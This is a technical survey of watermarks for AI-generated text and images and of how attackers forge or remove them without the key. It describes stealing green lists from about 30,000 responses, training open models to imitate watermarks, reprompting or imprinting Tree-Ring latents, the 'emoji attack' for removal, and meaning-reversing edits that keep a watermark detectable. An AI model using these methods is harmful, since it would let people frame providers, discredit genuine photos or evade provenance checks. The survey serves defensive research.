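# Cryptographic watermarks and forgery defences added to existing watermarks for generative models

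## Watermarks, secret keys and what forgery means

A watermark for a generative model is a signal in the model's text or images that people do not notice but the holder of a secret key can detect. The model's provider can use it to recognise its own output, for example to exclude it from training data collected from the web. The provider can also trace a suspicious text or image back to the model, but only if nobody else can write the signal. Forgery, which many papers call spoofing, means making the provider's detector find the watermark in content that its model did not produce, without having the key.

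Two lines of research try to prevent forgery. Cryptographers design new watermarks and prove that no efficient attacker can forge them, assuming some computational problem is hard. Other researchers add a defence to an existing watermark.

Forgers mainly aim to blame a provider for content its model didn't generate or to discredit real content. In *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker who uses an openly available model to write text that denies historical events or promotes violence, then adds a company's watermark to it. This damages the company's reputation and may expose it to lawsuits and regulatory action. An attacker who can copy the watermark onto a genuine photograph can also make a detector mark the photograph as machine-made. Anyone the photograph embarrasses can then cite that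 result to dismiss it.

### Embedding and detection

A watermark consists of two algorithms that share a key k. The embedding algorithm takes k, the model and a prompt, and returns a marked output. The detection algorithm takes k and any piece of content, and returns a score for how strongly the signal of k is present. The provider treats content that scores above a threshold τ as its own. Some unmarked content will score above any threshold by chance, and the share that does is the false-positive rate. Raising τ lowers this rate but causes the detector to miss more marked outputs.

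The best-known example for text is the scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Later schemes still build on it, including *BiMark* (2025), which calls it pioneering. A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, from a vocabulary of about 50,000 or more. At each step it gives every token a score, the logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Before the model chooses a token, the scheme feeds the key and the preceding token or tokens into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. That output splits the vocabulary, differently for each context, into a "green list", which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a "red list" with the rest. The scheme then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token. The model chooses as usual, but green tokens are now more likely.

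Adding δ mainly affects the choice of token where several tokens are about equally likely. After "Barack", the token "Obama" is so probable that δ hardly changes anything. Predictable text, such as a memorised passage or a standard line of code, therefore carries little watermark signal.

Detection does not need the model. The key holder recomputes the green list at every position and counts the green tokens. Call the count G and the length of the text T. A writer who knows nothing of the lists will hit green about γT times, with a variance of Tγ(1 − γ), so the detector computes

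z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would give. Take γ = 0.25 and a text of 200 tokens, 80 of them green. Chance would give 50, the standard deviation is √37.5 or about 6.1, and z comes to about 4.9. An unmarked text would score that high roughly once in two million cases. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use z > 4 as their threshold, which in this example means at least 75 green tokens and which corresponds to a false-positive rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, or about one text in 30,000. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2 they caught 99.4% of some 500 watermarked texts of about 200 tokens, and they flagged none of the human-written ones.

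That false-positive rate depends on the lists behaving as if they were random for the text in question. If a human author repeats the same phrase thirty times, it gets the same colour each time, and the count can drift far from γT even though the text has no watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues propose counting each repeated phrase only once.

They also saw that a secret key does not by itself keep the lists secret. An attacker can collect watermarked text and count which tokens follow which, and the bias towards green tokens will show up in the frequencies. If the lists depend on one preceding token, learning many of them takes "conceivable effort". If they depend on five, the table becomes impractically large, but editing one token also changes the lists at five later positions, so editing removes the watermark faster. The 2023 paper settles on two or three preceding tokens for the simple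 version of the scheme. Providers repeatedly face this trade-off between making a watermark hard to learn and making it hard to erase.

### An image example: Tree-Ring

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from an array of random numbers, the initial latent, and remove noise from it step by step until a picture remains. Older image watermarks alter the finished picture. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) instead puts the watermark into the initial latent and leaves the rest of the process unchanged.

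Wen and colleagues first use a Fourier transform to rewrite the array of random noise as a sum of waves of different frequencies. In a disc around the lowest frequencies, they replace the random values with the key, a set of concentric rings with one constant value along each ring. Rotating the picture rotates its Fourier transform by the same angle, and rings look the same after a rotation, so the mark survives. The ring values come from the same bell curve as ordinary noise, which keeps the effect on picture quality small. Wen and colleagues then transform the array back, and the model turns it into an image.

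To detect the mark, the provider has to work back from the image to the initial latent, which is called inversion. DDIM, a common sampling method, has no randomness after the start. At each step the model estimates the noise in the current array, and the sampler uses that estimate to compute the next, cleaner array. Inversion runs this calculation backwards, assuming that neighbouring steps change the array by nearly the same amount. The result is an estimate, since the provider usually doesn't know the prompt and inverts with an empty one. The detector then compares this estimate with the key inside the disc and averages the differences. An image counts as watermarked when the average falls below the threshold. Wen and colleagues can also compute a p-value, because inverting a natural image gives an array that looks like Gaussian noise.

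With the threshold set at a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector identified all the unaltered Stable Diffusion images. The ring version detected an average of 69.4% across the unaltered images and six kinds of damage, including a 75-degree rotation, JPEG compression and heavy cropping.

Anyone with the model can run inversion without a secret. Wen and colleagues counted on providers keeping their models private, which would stop attackers from checking their results. Publishing a model's weights removes this protection. Cloudflare's *An early look at cryptographic watermarks for AI-generated content* (2025) tested DDIM inversion on a public version of Stable Diffusion with 1,000 prompts and found that the estimate had the right sign for 82% of the numbers in the initial latent on average. An attacker then lacks only the ring pattern, and *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (2024) reports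 that averaging the inverted latents of many watermarked images reveals it.

In the Tree-Ring paper's threat model, the "Forger" tries to remove the watermark from an image and pass the image off as her own work. The name is confusing because "forger" usually refers to someone who adds a mark.

### Four separate properties

Researchers look for four properties in a watermark, and their names are easy to confuse. The definitions below follow *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026). An attacker is "efficient" if its running time grows at most polynomially with key length.

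| Property | What the attacker has | What the attacker cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | No key, no watermarked output, no answers from the detector | Make content that the detector flags, except by rare chance |
| Robustness | Watermarked outputs on request, and answers from the detector | Efficiently find a small change to an output that makes the detector miss it |
| Undetectability | Outputs on request, but no key and no detector | Efficiently tell watermarked output from ordinary output of the same model |
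| Unforgeability | Watermarked outputs on request, and answers from the detector | Efficiently make content far from all those outputs that the detector still flags |

Soundness and unforgeability both concern false positives, and they differ in the middle column. The one-in-30,000 figure for the green list is a soundness figure. Kirchenbauer and colleagues derive it for text written with no knowledge of the red-list rule, such as the work of a novelist or a student who has never seen the model's output. It gives no protection against someone who has collected and studied ten thousand outputs. It can also fail to cover honest writers. Lin and colleagues give the example of a user who thoroughly rewrites a watermarked answer, and note that human prose in general could pick up traces of watermarked text as more of it circulates.

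A scheme can also have some of the other properties without the rest. Digital signatures in a file's metadata, as in the C2PA provenance standard, are unforgeable as far as anyone knows, but they are visible and are lost when somebody strips the metadata, so they are neither undetectable nor robust. The green list is sound and survives a fair amount of editing, but it can be detected without the key. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes a test by Gloaguen and colleagues that queries a model with many combinations of earlier and immediately preceding text. If some immediately preceding contexts make a given token less likely regardless of the earlier text, while others never do, the model probably uses a green list.

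Undetectability and unforgeability cause the most confusion. An undetectable watermark can still be forged, because a person who copies a watermarked paragraph also copies its signal, without having to perceive it. The same is true if they copy most of the paragraph and change the rest. Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, introduce undetectability as a property that keeps watermarks "difficult for adversaries to detect and spoof", which suggests that one implies the other. Lin and colleagues start from existing schemes that are undetectable and robust, and add unforgeability as a further component because those schemes do not provide it.

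### The unforgeability game

Cryptographers define such properties as games between an attacker and the system. In Lin and colleagues' version, the provider first generates a secret key sk for embedding the mark and a verification key vk for detecting it. The attacker, which can be any efficient algorithm, sends the watermarked model as many prompts as its running time allows, choosing each one based on earlier responses. It can also submit any text to the detector and see the result. In the public-key version of the game, where anyone can check for the mark, the attacker has vk instead. At the end, it outputs one text, ζ.

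The attacker wins if the detector flags ζ although no stretch of ζ of a fixed length ℓ is close to any response it received. Write Φ(ζ*, y) = 1 if the stretch ζ* is close to the response y, and 0 if it is not. The watermark is unforgeable if, for every efficient attacker,

Pr[ Ver(vk, ζ) = 1, and Φ(ζ*, y) = 0 for every stretch ζ* of length ℓ and every response y ] ≤ negl(λ).

Ver is the detector, and λ is the security parameter, which governs the length of the keys. The term negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ, so a modest increase in key length makes success infeasible in practice. The simplest choice of Φ is Hamming closeness, under which two strings of equal length are close if they differ in at most a fraction δ of their positions (this δ is unrelated to the δ of the green list).

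Aremu and colleagues give a stricter formula as the standard definition. Q is the set of responses that the attacker received, and the requirement is

Pr[ Detect_k(x) > τ and x ∉ Q ] ≤ negl(λ).

Under this rule, any change to a response takes it out of Q. If an attacker moves one comma in an essay and the detector still flags it, the attacker has produced a forgery. Ordinary digital signatures use the same rule, which is right for contracts and software updates but conflicts with robustness in a watermark. An attacker can ask for one response and replace a single word. A robust watermark survives so small a change, so the detector will almost always flag the edited text and the attacker will win. No watermark can therefore be both robust and strictly unforgeable.

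The closeness test Φ resolves the conflict by setting one boundary for both properties. Robustness then requires the detector to flag any text close to a genuine output, and unforgeability requires it to flag nothing else. Both properties therefore depend on how Φ defines closeness, and a text can differ from an output by only a few characters and mean the opposite. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate how well their watermark survives editing. In their example, half the vocabulary is on the green list and all 1,000 tokens of the text are green. After an adversary changes 200 tokens in the way that most damages the watermark, the score is still about 6.3, far above the threshold of 4. They present this as a strength because it makes the watermark hard to remove, but an attacker could also use 200 changes to make a news report claim the reverse of what the model wrote, and the provider's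 detector would still flag it as the model's output. Lin and colleagues accept that a text may count as close and still not deserve attribution to the provider, and they doubt that any single Φ could give the right answer in every case.

Aremu and colleagues evaluate their defence with another game. The attacker wins only by producing harmful content that the provider's model would refuse to write and that the provider's detection rule accepts as genuine. The attacker has no access to the detector, and the game does not consider partial attribution. These choices are reasonable for a provider that worries about being framed and keeps its detector private. However, a success rate measured in this game cannot be substituted for the probability in Lin and colleagues' game, where the attacker may query the detector and can win with any text far from the genuine outputs.

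### Two meanings of "post-hoc", and the contrast at issue

The literature uses "post-hoc" in two senses. Lin and colleagues call a watermarking scheme post-hoc if it generates the content normally and then modifies it to carry the signal, and they give Google's SynthID watermark for images as an example. Tree-Ring is not post-hoc in this sense, because its signal is in place before the first pixel is generated, and neither is the green list. Aremu and colleagues use the word for adding a defence to a watermark that already exists. They write that their protection against forgery can be applied post-hoc to any existing watermark, and they apply it to Tree-Ring, among others. "Add-on defence" is a clearer name for this second kind.

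In the defence proposed by Aremu and colleagues, the provider holds several keys, picks one at random for each output, and accepts content as genuine only if exactly one key detects a watermark. They contrast it favourably with cryptographic watermarks, which they say depend on computational hardness assumptions and require new schemes designed from scratch. A hardness assumption is the unproved claim that no efficient algorithm solves a certain computational problem. Accepting one allows a proof that covers every efficient attack within the security game, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Cloudflare contrasts this with watermarks based on deep learning, whose designers have to retrain them as new attacks appear. The add-on defence needs no hardness assumption, but its guarantee is weaker. Aremu and colleagues describe it as a conditional statistical bound that falls short of cryptographic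 unforgeability.

Lin and colleagues combine a signature with an existing undetectable scheme, and they suggest that one could also add such a signature to finished content, with some loss of robustness. A defence described as working with "any existing watermark" needs a watermark that offers several keys the detector can tell apart. According to *Hidden in the Noise* (2024), Tree-Ring has few such keys. Aremu and colleagues used up to four when they tried their defence on it.

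## How watermarks are forged without the key

An attacker without the key has to get the signal from the provider's own outputs. In forgery by learning, the attacker collects many watermarked texts or images, infers the pattern the key leaves in them, and reproduces it in new content. Forgery by reuse needs only one genuine output. The attacker copies its signal to other content or changes its meaning with small edits. A defence can stop one kind of forgery but not the other. For example, changing keys often gives an attacker fewer outputs per key to learn from, but it does not stop someone from editing a single watermarked paragraph.

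### What attackers need

Published attacks assume different amounts of four resources: samples of watermarked output, answers from the detector, access to models, and knowledge of the scheme.

Forgery attacks use anywhere from a single watermarked image to 30,000 watermarked text responses. Samples without the watermark also help, because the attacker can compare the two sets to see what the watermark changed. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) point out that public collections of older ChatGPT and Claude responses would provide these unwatermarked samples if those providers began to watermark.

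A provider may keep its detector private, let anyone query it for a yes-or-no result, or reveal the exact score. With yes-or-no results, an attacker can make several forgeries and keep one that passes. Exact scores reveal far more, because the attacker can swap a single word and tell from the change in score whether the new word is on the green list. Jovanović and colleagues left exact scores out of their study for that reason.

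Nearly every attacker has a model of some kind, since capable open ones are free. Some text attacks also need the provider to return the probabilities of candidate tokens with each response. The success of image attacks depends on how closely the attacker's model resembles the provider's. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the model the provider uses for detection, grey-box if they have a closely related one, and black-box if their model is unrelated.

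Security researchers usually follow Kerckhoffs' principle and assume that the attacker knows everything about the watermarking scheme except the key. Jovanović and colleagues make this assumption, but some newer attacks work without knowing which scheme the provider uses.

### Estimating which tokens the key favours

In an early demonstration of text forgery in 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues queried a small model to work out its green lists, then wrote a passage by hand that the detector flagged. Kirchenbauer and colleagues expected longer contexts to make this impractical. In their later variant SelfHash, a token's colour depends on itself and the three tokens before it. Researchers considered SelfHash safe from forgery, but Jovanović and colleagues automated the learning of green lists and forged it reliably.

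The attacker sends the provider's model 30,000 ordinary prompts and records the three tokens that precede each token in the responses. The attacker also runs the prompts through an open model without a watermark, then compares how often each token follows each three-token context in the two sets. If a token follows some context 4.5% of the time in the provider's text and 3% in the unmarked text, the ratio is 1.5, which suggests that the token is green there. The attacker turns the ratio into a score between 0 and 1 by capping it at 2 and dividing by 2, which gives 0.75 here. Any ratio below 1 scores zero.

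Most three-token contexts appear rarely or never, even in 30,000 responses, so the attack exploits the way SelfHash uses the context. SelfHash computes a hash, a number that looks random, for the candidate token and each of the three tokens before it. It then chooses the list using only the smallest of these four hashes, the key and the candidate's own hash. At most one of the three preceding tokens therefore affects the choice, and a token with a low hash decides the list in most contexts where it appears. The attacker can estimate which token that is from the data, and then has far more examples for each frequency because it depends on one preceding token instead of three. When Jovanović and colleagues removed this step, average success fell from around 80% to below 50%.

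To forge a text, the attacker lets the open model write it and raises the logit l of each candidate token T in proportion to its score s*:

l′(T) = l(T) + δ_att · s*(T, context).

This imitates the real scheme, with the attacker's estimate in place of the key and a bonus δ_att of the attacker's choosing.

The 30,000 queries cost $42 at the ChatGPT prices of January 2024, and about 10,000 worked nearly as well. After paying once, the attacker can forge any number of texts. Jovanović and colleagues counted a forgery as successful if the detector flagged it at a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 and GPT-4 rated its quality at 6.5 or more out of 10. When the attacker used the open model Mistral-7B to write texts of around 450 tokens, 80% to 86% of forgeries against SelfHash succeeded. A variant that uses all three preceding tokens in choosing the list was more resistant, but 54% to 77% of forgeries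 still succeeded. The attacker had no access to the detector in these tests. When the attacker could use the detector to pick the best of five attempts, the success rate was close to 100%. The attack also succeeded against a provider with several keys.

The attack also worked for forging watermarks on harmful text, the use that worries providers most. One of the attacked models refused every harmful request in the test set, while Mistral-7B refused only 4%. The attacker learned the watermark from harmless responses, then used Mistral-7B to write harmful text that carried it. This succeeded 83% to 87% of the time against SelfHash.

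These results weaken the claim that watermarks must trade resistance to learning against resistance to erasure. An attacker who has estimated the green lists can also use them to erase a watermark, by lowering the scores of green tokens instead of raising them. This raised a paraphrasing tool's success rate at removing SelfHash from almost zero to over 80% on long texts. A provider who accepts a learnable watermark because it resists erasure may therefore find that it is easy to erase as well.

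### Training a model to write the watermark

An attacker can also forge a watermark without working out the green lists, by training an open model on watermarked text until the detector flags the model's output. Gu and colleagues studied this method, called distillation, in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*. In *RLSpoofer*, Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026) re-ran Gu's method with 10,000 training pairs, each consisting of an unmarked text and a watermarked model's paraphrase of it. They counted the trained model's paraphrase of a new text as a success if the detector flagged it and its meaning stayed close to the original. Against the basic green-list scheme, the method succeeded in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on which open model they trained.

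It reached only 6% to 9% against permute-and-flip (PF), which keeps the model's probabilities unchanged and uses the key to steer the random draw between tokens. Researchers call such schemes distortion-free because, averaged over all possible keys, the output follows the model's usual distribution. Distillation therefore has little to learn from. But a provider uses one fixed key, so its outputs taken together still favour some tokens.

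*DITTO* (2025) extends distillation by measuring the trained model's preferences and reproducing them in new text. Huang and colleagues tested it on a green-list variant with a four-billion-parameter model. The detector flagged 94% of the rewrites, but only 56% were both flagged and close enough in meaning to the originals.

Huang and colleagues' own attack needs just 100 pairs. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out outputs and training reinforces those that earn a high reward. The reward for each token is

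r = c · log(P_wm / P_h),

where P_wm is the token's probability in watermarked text and P_h its probability in ordinary text. The attacker knows neither, so an open model estimates both, once after reading the watermarked paraphrase and once after reading the original. The weight c is one minus the probability of the most likely token. It shrinks the reward wherever only one word makes sense, since forcing a different word there would damage the text. When Huang and colleagues removed this weight, success against the green-list variant fell from 56.5% to 35.5%. A separate reward keeps the meaning intact, and another part of the training keeps the model close to the paraphrases it has seen.

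With 100 pairs, the attack succeeded in 52% to 58% of cases against the basic green-list scheme, about as often as distillation did with 10,000 pairs. Against PF, the success rate was 62% with the four-billion-parameter model and 29% to 50% with four other models.

The PF figures deserve some caution. Doubling the training set to 200 pairs cut success from about 61% to 25%, although an attack that learns from examples would be expected to improve with more of them. Huang and colleagues also trained the attacker on text from a different watermark, a green-list scheme called SWEET, and 47% of its rewrites kept the original meaning and were flagged by the PF detector. If the two keys were independent, the attacker could not have learned anything about PF's key from SWEET text. Part of the success may come from features of the rewrites that raise the PF score whatever the key is. An attacker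 trained on PF text almost never succeeded in forging SWEET's watermark.

A more direct attack on distortion-free schemes is to estimate the secret key. *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and reports accurate estimates from only a few samples.

### Averaging images

The simplest way to learn an image watermark is to average many watermarked images. If the scheme adds roughly the same pattern to every image, the pictures cancel out and the pattern remains, as happens with Tree-Ring's rings.

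Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation*, tried averaging on autoregressive image generators, a newer kind of generator that builds a picture from a sequence of tokens, much as a language model builds a text. Several research groups have adapted the green list to these generators. One such scheme, BitMark, works on a generator that produces bits and always favours the same two-bit patterns, 01 and 10, so every image carries the same statistical bias.

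The average of 5,000 BitMark images contained a regular pattern that the detector recognised, with a p-value of 3 × 10⁻³³. Adding this pattern directly to photographs spoiled them without raising the detector's score enough for them to pass as watermarked. Müller and colleagues then imitated the pattern by converting photographs into sums of waves and strengthening a regular set of frequencies, which requires no model. This gave median p-values between about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³¹ over 100 runs, and the stronger settings altered the photographs more visibly.

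### Reusing the signal of one image

*Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2024) showed that an attacker can forge a watermark in the initial latent, such as Tree-Ring's, without the provider's model. The attacker takes one watermarked image, such as one posted online, and inverts it with a different diffusion model. This produces a rough copy of the provider's initial latent that still contains the watermark.

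The attacker can use this copy in two ways. Reprompting generates a new image from the copied latent with any prompt. *Forging Tree-Ring* (2026), which reproduced the attack, describes forged images that look nothing like the original and still pass the genuine detector. This suits an attacker who wants to blame the provider for an offensive picture. Imprinting starts from an existing picture, such as a real news photograph. Optimisation makes small changes to the photograph's latent until inverting the photograph gives something close to the watermarked latent. The photograph keeps its content, and the detector marks it as machine-made. Imprinting takes roughly a hundred times as much computation per image as reprompting.

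Other work has reduced the computation that single-image forgery needs or varied the method. Jain and colleagues (2025) also forge watermarks in the initial latent from one image, by optimising against the encoder that diffusion models use to compress pictures. *Forging Tree-Ring* describes a later attack, Plug-and-Plant, which regenerates the picture through an ordinary diffusion model without optimisation. Its developers report that the detector found the watermark in up to 100% of forgeries across two dozen combinations of model, data and watermark. *SemBind* (2026) also tested imprinting on a watermark built from a pseudorandom code, an error-correcting code whose codewords look random to anyone without the key.

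It may seem odd that inversion with the wrong model is good enough. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings*, argue that the mismatch between the two models does limit the attacker. They treat forgery as a problem of copying a signal through an imperfect channel and derive a lower bound on the error in the copied latent:

D_min(R) ≥ D_irr + σ² · 2^(−2(R − I_pen)).

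R is the amount of information the attacker gets through, σ² is the variance of the latent, and D_irr measures how much the two models disagree about which latent produced an image. The penalty I_pen grows with that disagreement and reduces the information the attacker can use. As R grows, the second term vanishes but D_irr remains, so an attacker with a mismatched model cannot copy the latent perfectly, however much computing they use.

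The bound assumes that latents follow a bell curve. It limits how accurate the copy can be but does not rule out a successful forgery. A provider's detector has to tolerate some error, because inversion is inexact even with the correct model and a useful watermark must survive compression and cropping. A forgery succeeds whenever the copying error is within that tolerance. Lee and colleagues therefore use the leftover error to recognise forged images before the watermark check.

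Autoregressive generators have no initial latent to invert, but an attacker can still forge their watermarks using one watermarked image. In an attack by Müller and colleagues, small changes to a photograph's pixels lead an encoder, the network that compresses images into latent form, to give it nearly the same representation as the watermarked image. Success depends heavily on the scheme and the attacker's encoder. For three schemes that mark whole tokens, the detector flagged only 6% to 10% of photographs forged with an unrelated encoder, at a false-positive rate of 1%. When the attacker used the provider's own encoder, the detector flagged 100% for IndexMark and 79% for ClusterMark, but only 15% for WMAR. BitMark was much easier to forge, with unrelated encoders exceeding 50% on average and the best one reaching 88%.

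BitMark is meant to help model developers recognise images their own models generated and leave them out of training data, which gives people a new reason to forge it. A photographer who doesn't want a company to train on her pictures could add the company's watermark to them so that its filter removes them. Müller and colleagues call this Watermark Mimicry.

They also looked at whether a stricter threshold would stop the forgeries, and found that it would do so only by giving up other things BitMark is for. Genuine images that someone had tried to strip of the watermark scored in the same range as many forged ones, so a threshold that rejects the forgeries also misses those images. BitMark is also meant to detect the output of models trained on marked images, which inherit its signal. When marked images made up 10% of the training data, the median p-value of the resulting model's images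 was only 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. Many forgeries show a much stronger signal than that.

### Changing the meaning of a genuine text

Watermarked text is even easier to reuse, because a small edit can reverse its meaning. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes a 2024 demonstration of this attack, called piggyback spoofing, by Pang and colleagues. They changed a few words of a watermarked response, or inserted harmful content such as hate speech, and the watermark remained detectable. The attacker needs only one response from the provider, without a model, a detector or knowledge of the scheme.

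Take the 200-token text with 80 green tokens from the earlier example, which scored about 4.9, and suppose that it says a vaccine is safe for children. Inserting "not" makes the text one token longer and changes the green list for the next token. In the worst case the new word is red and the next token turns from green to red. The count falls to 79 out of 201, and

z = (79 − 50.25) / √(201 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.7.

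The detector still flags the text, and the score has barely moved.

An attacker can forge text under any robust watermark by changing a few tokens in a long enough genuine response to reverse one of its claims. Suppose the watermark survives changes to any fraction ρ of the tokens, and reversing the claim takes k changes. A response of n tokens allows ρn changes, so the attack succeeds whenever n is at least k/ρ. For example, if the watermark tolerates changes to 10% of the tokens and the attacker needs three, a response of 30 tokens is long enough. The attack requires neither the key nor any detail of the scheme, so it also works on cryptographic watermarks. Designers can prevent it only by measuring how close a text is to the original by its meaning, rather than by the number of changed tokens.

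Huang and colleagues note that this attack limits the forger to texts close to one that the model would generate, whereas an attacker who has learned the green lists can watermark any text. Still, the forger chooses the prompt and can ask for a harmless text on the right subject.

### Comparing attacks by what they require

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different models, thresholds and quality tests. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test bench and sorts attacks on text watermarks by the access the attacker needs. It mainly covers removal, and its forgery test was small, with eight runs of 100 outputs each on one model and four settings of the green-list scheme.

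DE-MARK, an attack by Chen and colleagues, queries the provider one token at a time and uses the probabilities it returns. In a comparison with the attack by Jovanović and colleagues, DE-MARK made about 20,000 such queries. The detector flagged 98% to 100% of its forgeries, but only 56% to 80% of the genuinely watermarked texts in the same runs. Between 47% and 64% of the forgeries were both flagged and good enough for an automatic quality judge.

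The other attack failed almost completely, with 0% to 1% of its forgeries flagged. Jovanović and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% to 96% for it on a closely related green-list scheme with a stricter threshold. The attacked model and the settings differed, and either may explain the gap. The failure does not invalidate the original result, but it suggests that the attack needs more tuning to its target than the $42 price implies.

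An attacker who knows the green lists should be able to erase the watermark as well as forge it. But in the two settings where the lists depended on three preceding tokens, DE-MARK removed no watermarks, while 98% and 100% of its forgeries passed. Li and colleagues present their forgery runs as a feasibility check, and the results are best read that way.

The table below lists what each attack takes from the provider. The success rates come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the attacks.

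| Attack | Taken from the provider | Also needed | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating token preferences (Jovanović and colleagues) | 30,000 responses | Open text model; the scheme's parameters | 80–86% against SelfHash; 0–1% in the runs by Li and colleagues |
| DE-MARK (run by Li and colleagues) | About 20,000 token queries, with probabilities | Knowledge that the scheme uses green lists | 98–100% flagged; 47–64% also of adequate quality |
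| Distillation (run by Huang and colleagues) | 10,000 paraphrases | Open model to train | 36–60% against the green list; 6–9% against PF |
| Reinforcement learning (Huang and colleagues) | 100 paraphrases | Open model to train | 52–58% against the green list; 29–62% against PF |
| Reprompting (*Forging Tree-Ring*) | One image | Open diffusion model; knowledge that the mark is in the initial latent | Forgeries pass the Tree-Ring detector |
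| Matching one image's representation (Müller and colleagues) | One image | Unrelated image encoder | 6–10% against token schemes; up to 88% against BitMark |
| Meaning-changing edits | One response | Nothing | Passes while the edits stay within the watermark's robustness |

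## Watermarks that cannot be told from ordinary output

Attacks that learn a watermark need a measurable difference between watermarked and ordinary output. An undetectable watermark leaves no difference that an efficient attacker can measure without the key, but an attacker can still forge it by reusing watermarked output.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reject and Report*, define undetectability for images with a game that works equally well for text. An attacker A knows the model's weights and sends prompts of its choice to one of two systems. Wat returns watermarked output and Gen returns ordinary output. The attacker then outputs 1 if it believes that it faced Wat. The watermark is undetectable if, for every efficient attacker,

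Pr[A outputs 1 with Wat] − Pr[A outputs 1 with Gen] ≤ negl(λ).

The attacker can send many prompts and choose each one after seeing the earlier responses. If the attacker can send only one, the definition reduces to the weaker property of distortion-freeness, which the permute-and-flip scheme has.

An undetectable watermark also protects the quality of a model's output. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, point out that a provider cannot test a watermark's effect on every use of its model. With an undetectable watermark, no efficient test of quality can give a noticeably different result than it would without the watermark, because such a test could be used to detect it.

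### Replacing random draws with keyed ones

Christ, Gunn and Zamir defined undetectability and built the first watermarks that have it in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). These watermarks keep the model's probabilities and change only the source of the random numbers. If a text is treated as a string of bits and the model gives the next bit a probability p of being 1, the computer normally draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and writes a 1 if u is at most p. The watermarks replace some of these draws with numbers that a pseudorandom function computes from the secret key and a seed.

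The seed must never repeat, and the detector must be able to find it again, so the scheme takes it from the text. It starts with truly random draws and keeps a running total of how surprising the text has been, adding log₂(1/q) for each bit that had probability q. A bit with probability 0.5 adds 1, and a bit with probability 0.99 adds about 0.014. When the total reaches the security parameter, say 128, the scheme uses that stretch of text as the seed for the draws that follow. The model had only about a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of writing that exact stretch.

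To detect the watermark, the key holder tries stretches of the text as seeds, recomputes the draws and checks whether the later bits match them more often than expected by chance. The draws look random to anyone without the key. A green-list watermark with a context of one to three tokens lacks this protection because such short contexts recur often, which exposes the bias.

The long seed makes the watermark fragile. Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* that typical language-model output has around one bit of entropy per word, so a 128-bit seed takes up roughly 130 words. Changing any one of those words changes every draw computed from the seed. An editor who replaces one word in every hundred therefore changes every seed.

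Christ and Gunn describe a simplified version that shows why this is hard to avoid. Each bit is a keyed function F of the ℓ bits before it:

xᵢ = F(xᵢ₋ℓ, …, xᵢ₋₁).

The detector counts how many bits satisfy this equation. If an editor flips each bit with probability p, all ℓ + 1 bits in an equation survive with probability (1 − p)^(ℓ+1). With ℓ = 128, about 27% of the equations survive when the editor flips 1% of the bits, but about 0.1% when the editor flips 5%. A smaller ℓ resists editing better, but contexts start to repeat after about 2^(ℓ/2) outputs, which makes the watermark detectable. With ℓ = 20, that takes about a thousand outputs.

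A user can even have the chatbot do most of the watermark removal. Cloudflare describes the "emoji attack", in which the user asks the chatbot to include a simple pattern in its answer and then deletes the pattern. The remaining text reads normally, but the detector can no longer find the stretches of text that served as seeds.

A provider could avoid seeds in the text by using the same random string for every response and storing it as the key. The detector compares the text with the stored string, which tolerates many edits. But the word at each position would lean towards the same choices in every response. Choosing from a list of stored strings makes this less obvious, though the detector has to try them all. Christ and Gunn note that if detection runs in polynomial time, a polynomial-time attacker can still notice the repetition. Wang and Shang address the limited variety with a scheme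 based on probabilistic automata. Their practical version allows exponentially many different generations, but their proof of undetectability covers a separate, theoretical construction.

### Pseudorandom codes

Christ and Gunn's solution is a pseudorandom code. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it after some bits have flipped, but the redundancy gives the codewords a visible structure. In a pseudorandom code, only the key holder can see that structure, and the codewords look like random bits to everyone else.

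The provider generates a fresh codeword for each response and uses its bits in place of random ones. The text must follow the codeword closely enough for the detector to recover it, while preserving the model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives the next bit a probability p of being 1, where p is at most one half. If the codeword bit is 0, the sampler writes 0. If it is 1, the sampler writes 1 with probability 2p and 0 otherwise. Averaged over a random codeword bit, the chance of writing 1 is exactly p. For p above one half, the same rule applies with 0 and 1 swapped.

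Under this rule, the text bit equals the codeword bit with probability 1/2 + min(p, 1 − p). They always agree when p is 0.5, agree 80% of the time when p is 0.3, and agree 51% of the time when p is 0.01. The text is therefore a noisy copy of the codeword, with more errors where the text is more predictable, and the detector can decode it directly without the model or the prompt.

The code itself relies on parity checks. A parity check is a small set of positions where a codeword must have an even number of 1s. Christ and Gunn build the code in these steps:

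1. Choose r secret checks at random, each covering t of the n positions. They form the rows of a matrix P.
2. Choose a random matrix G whose columns all satisfy the checks, so that PG = 0 in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.
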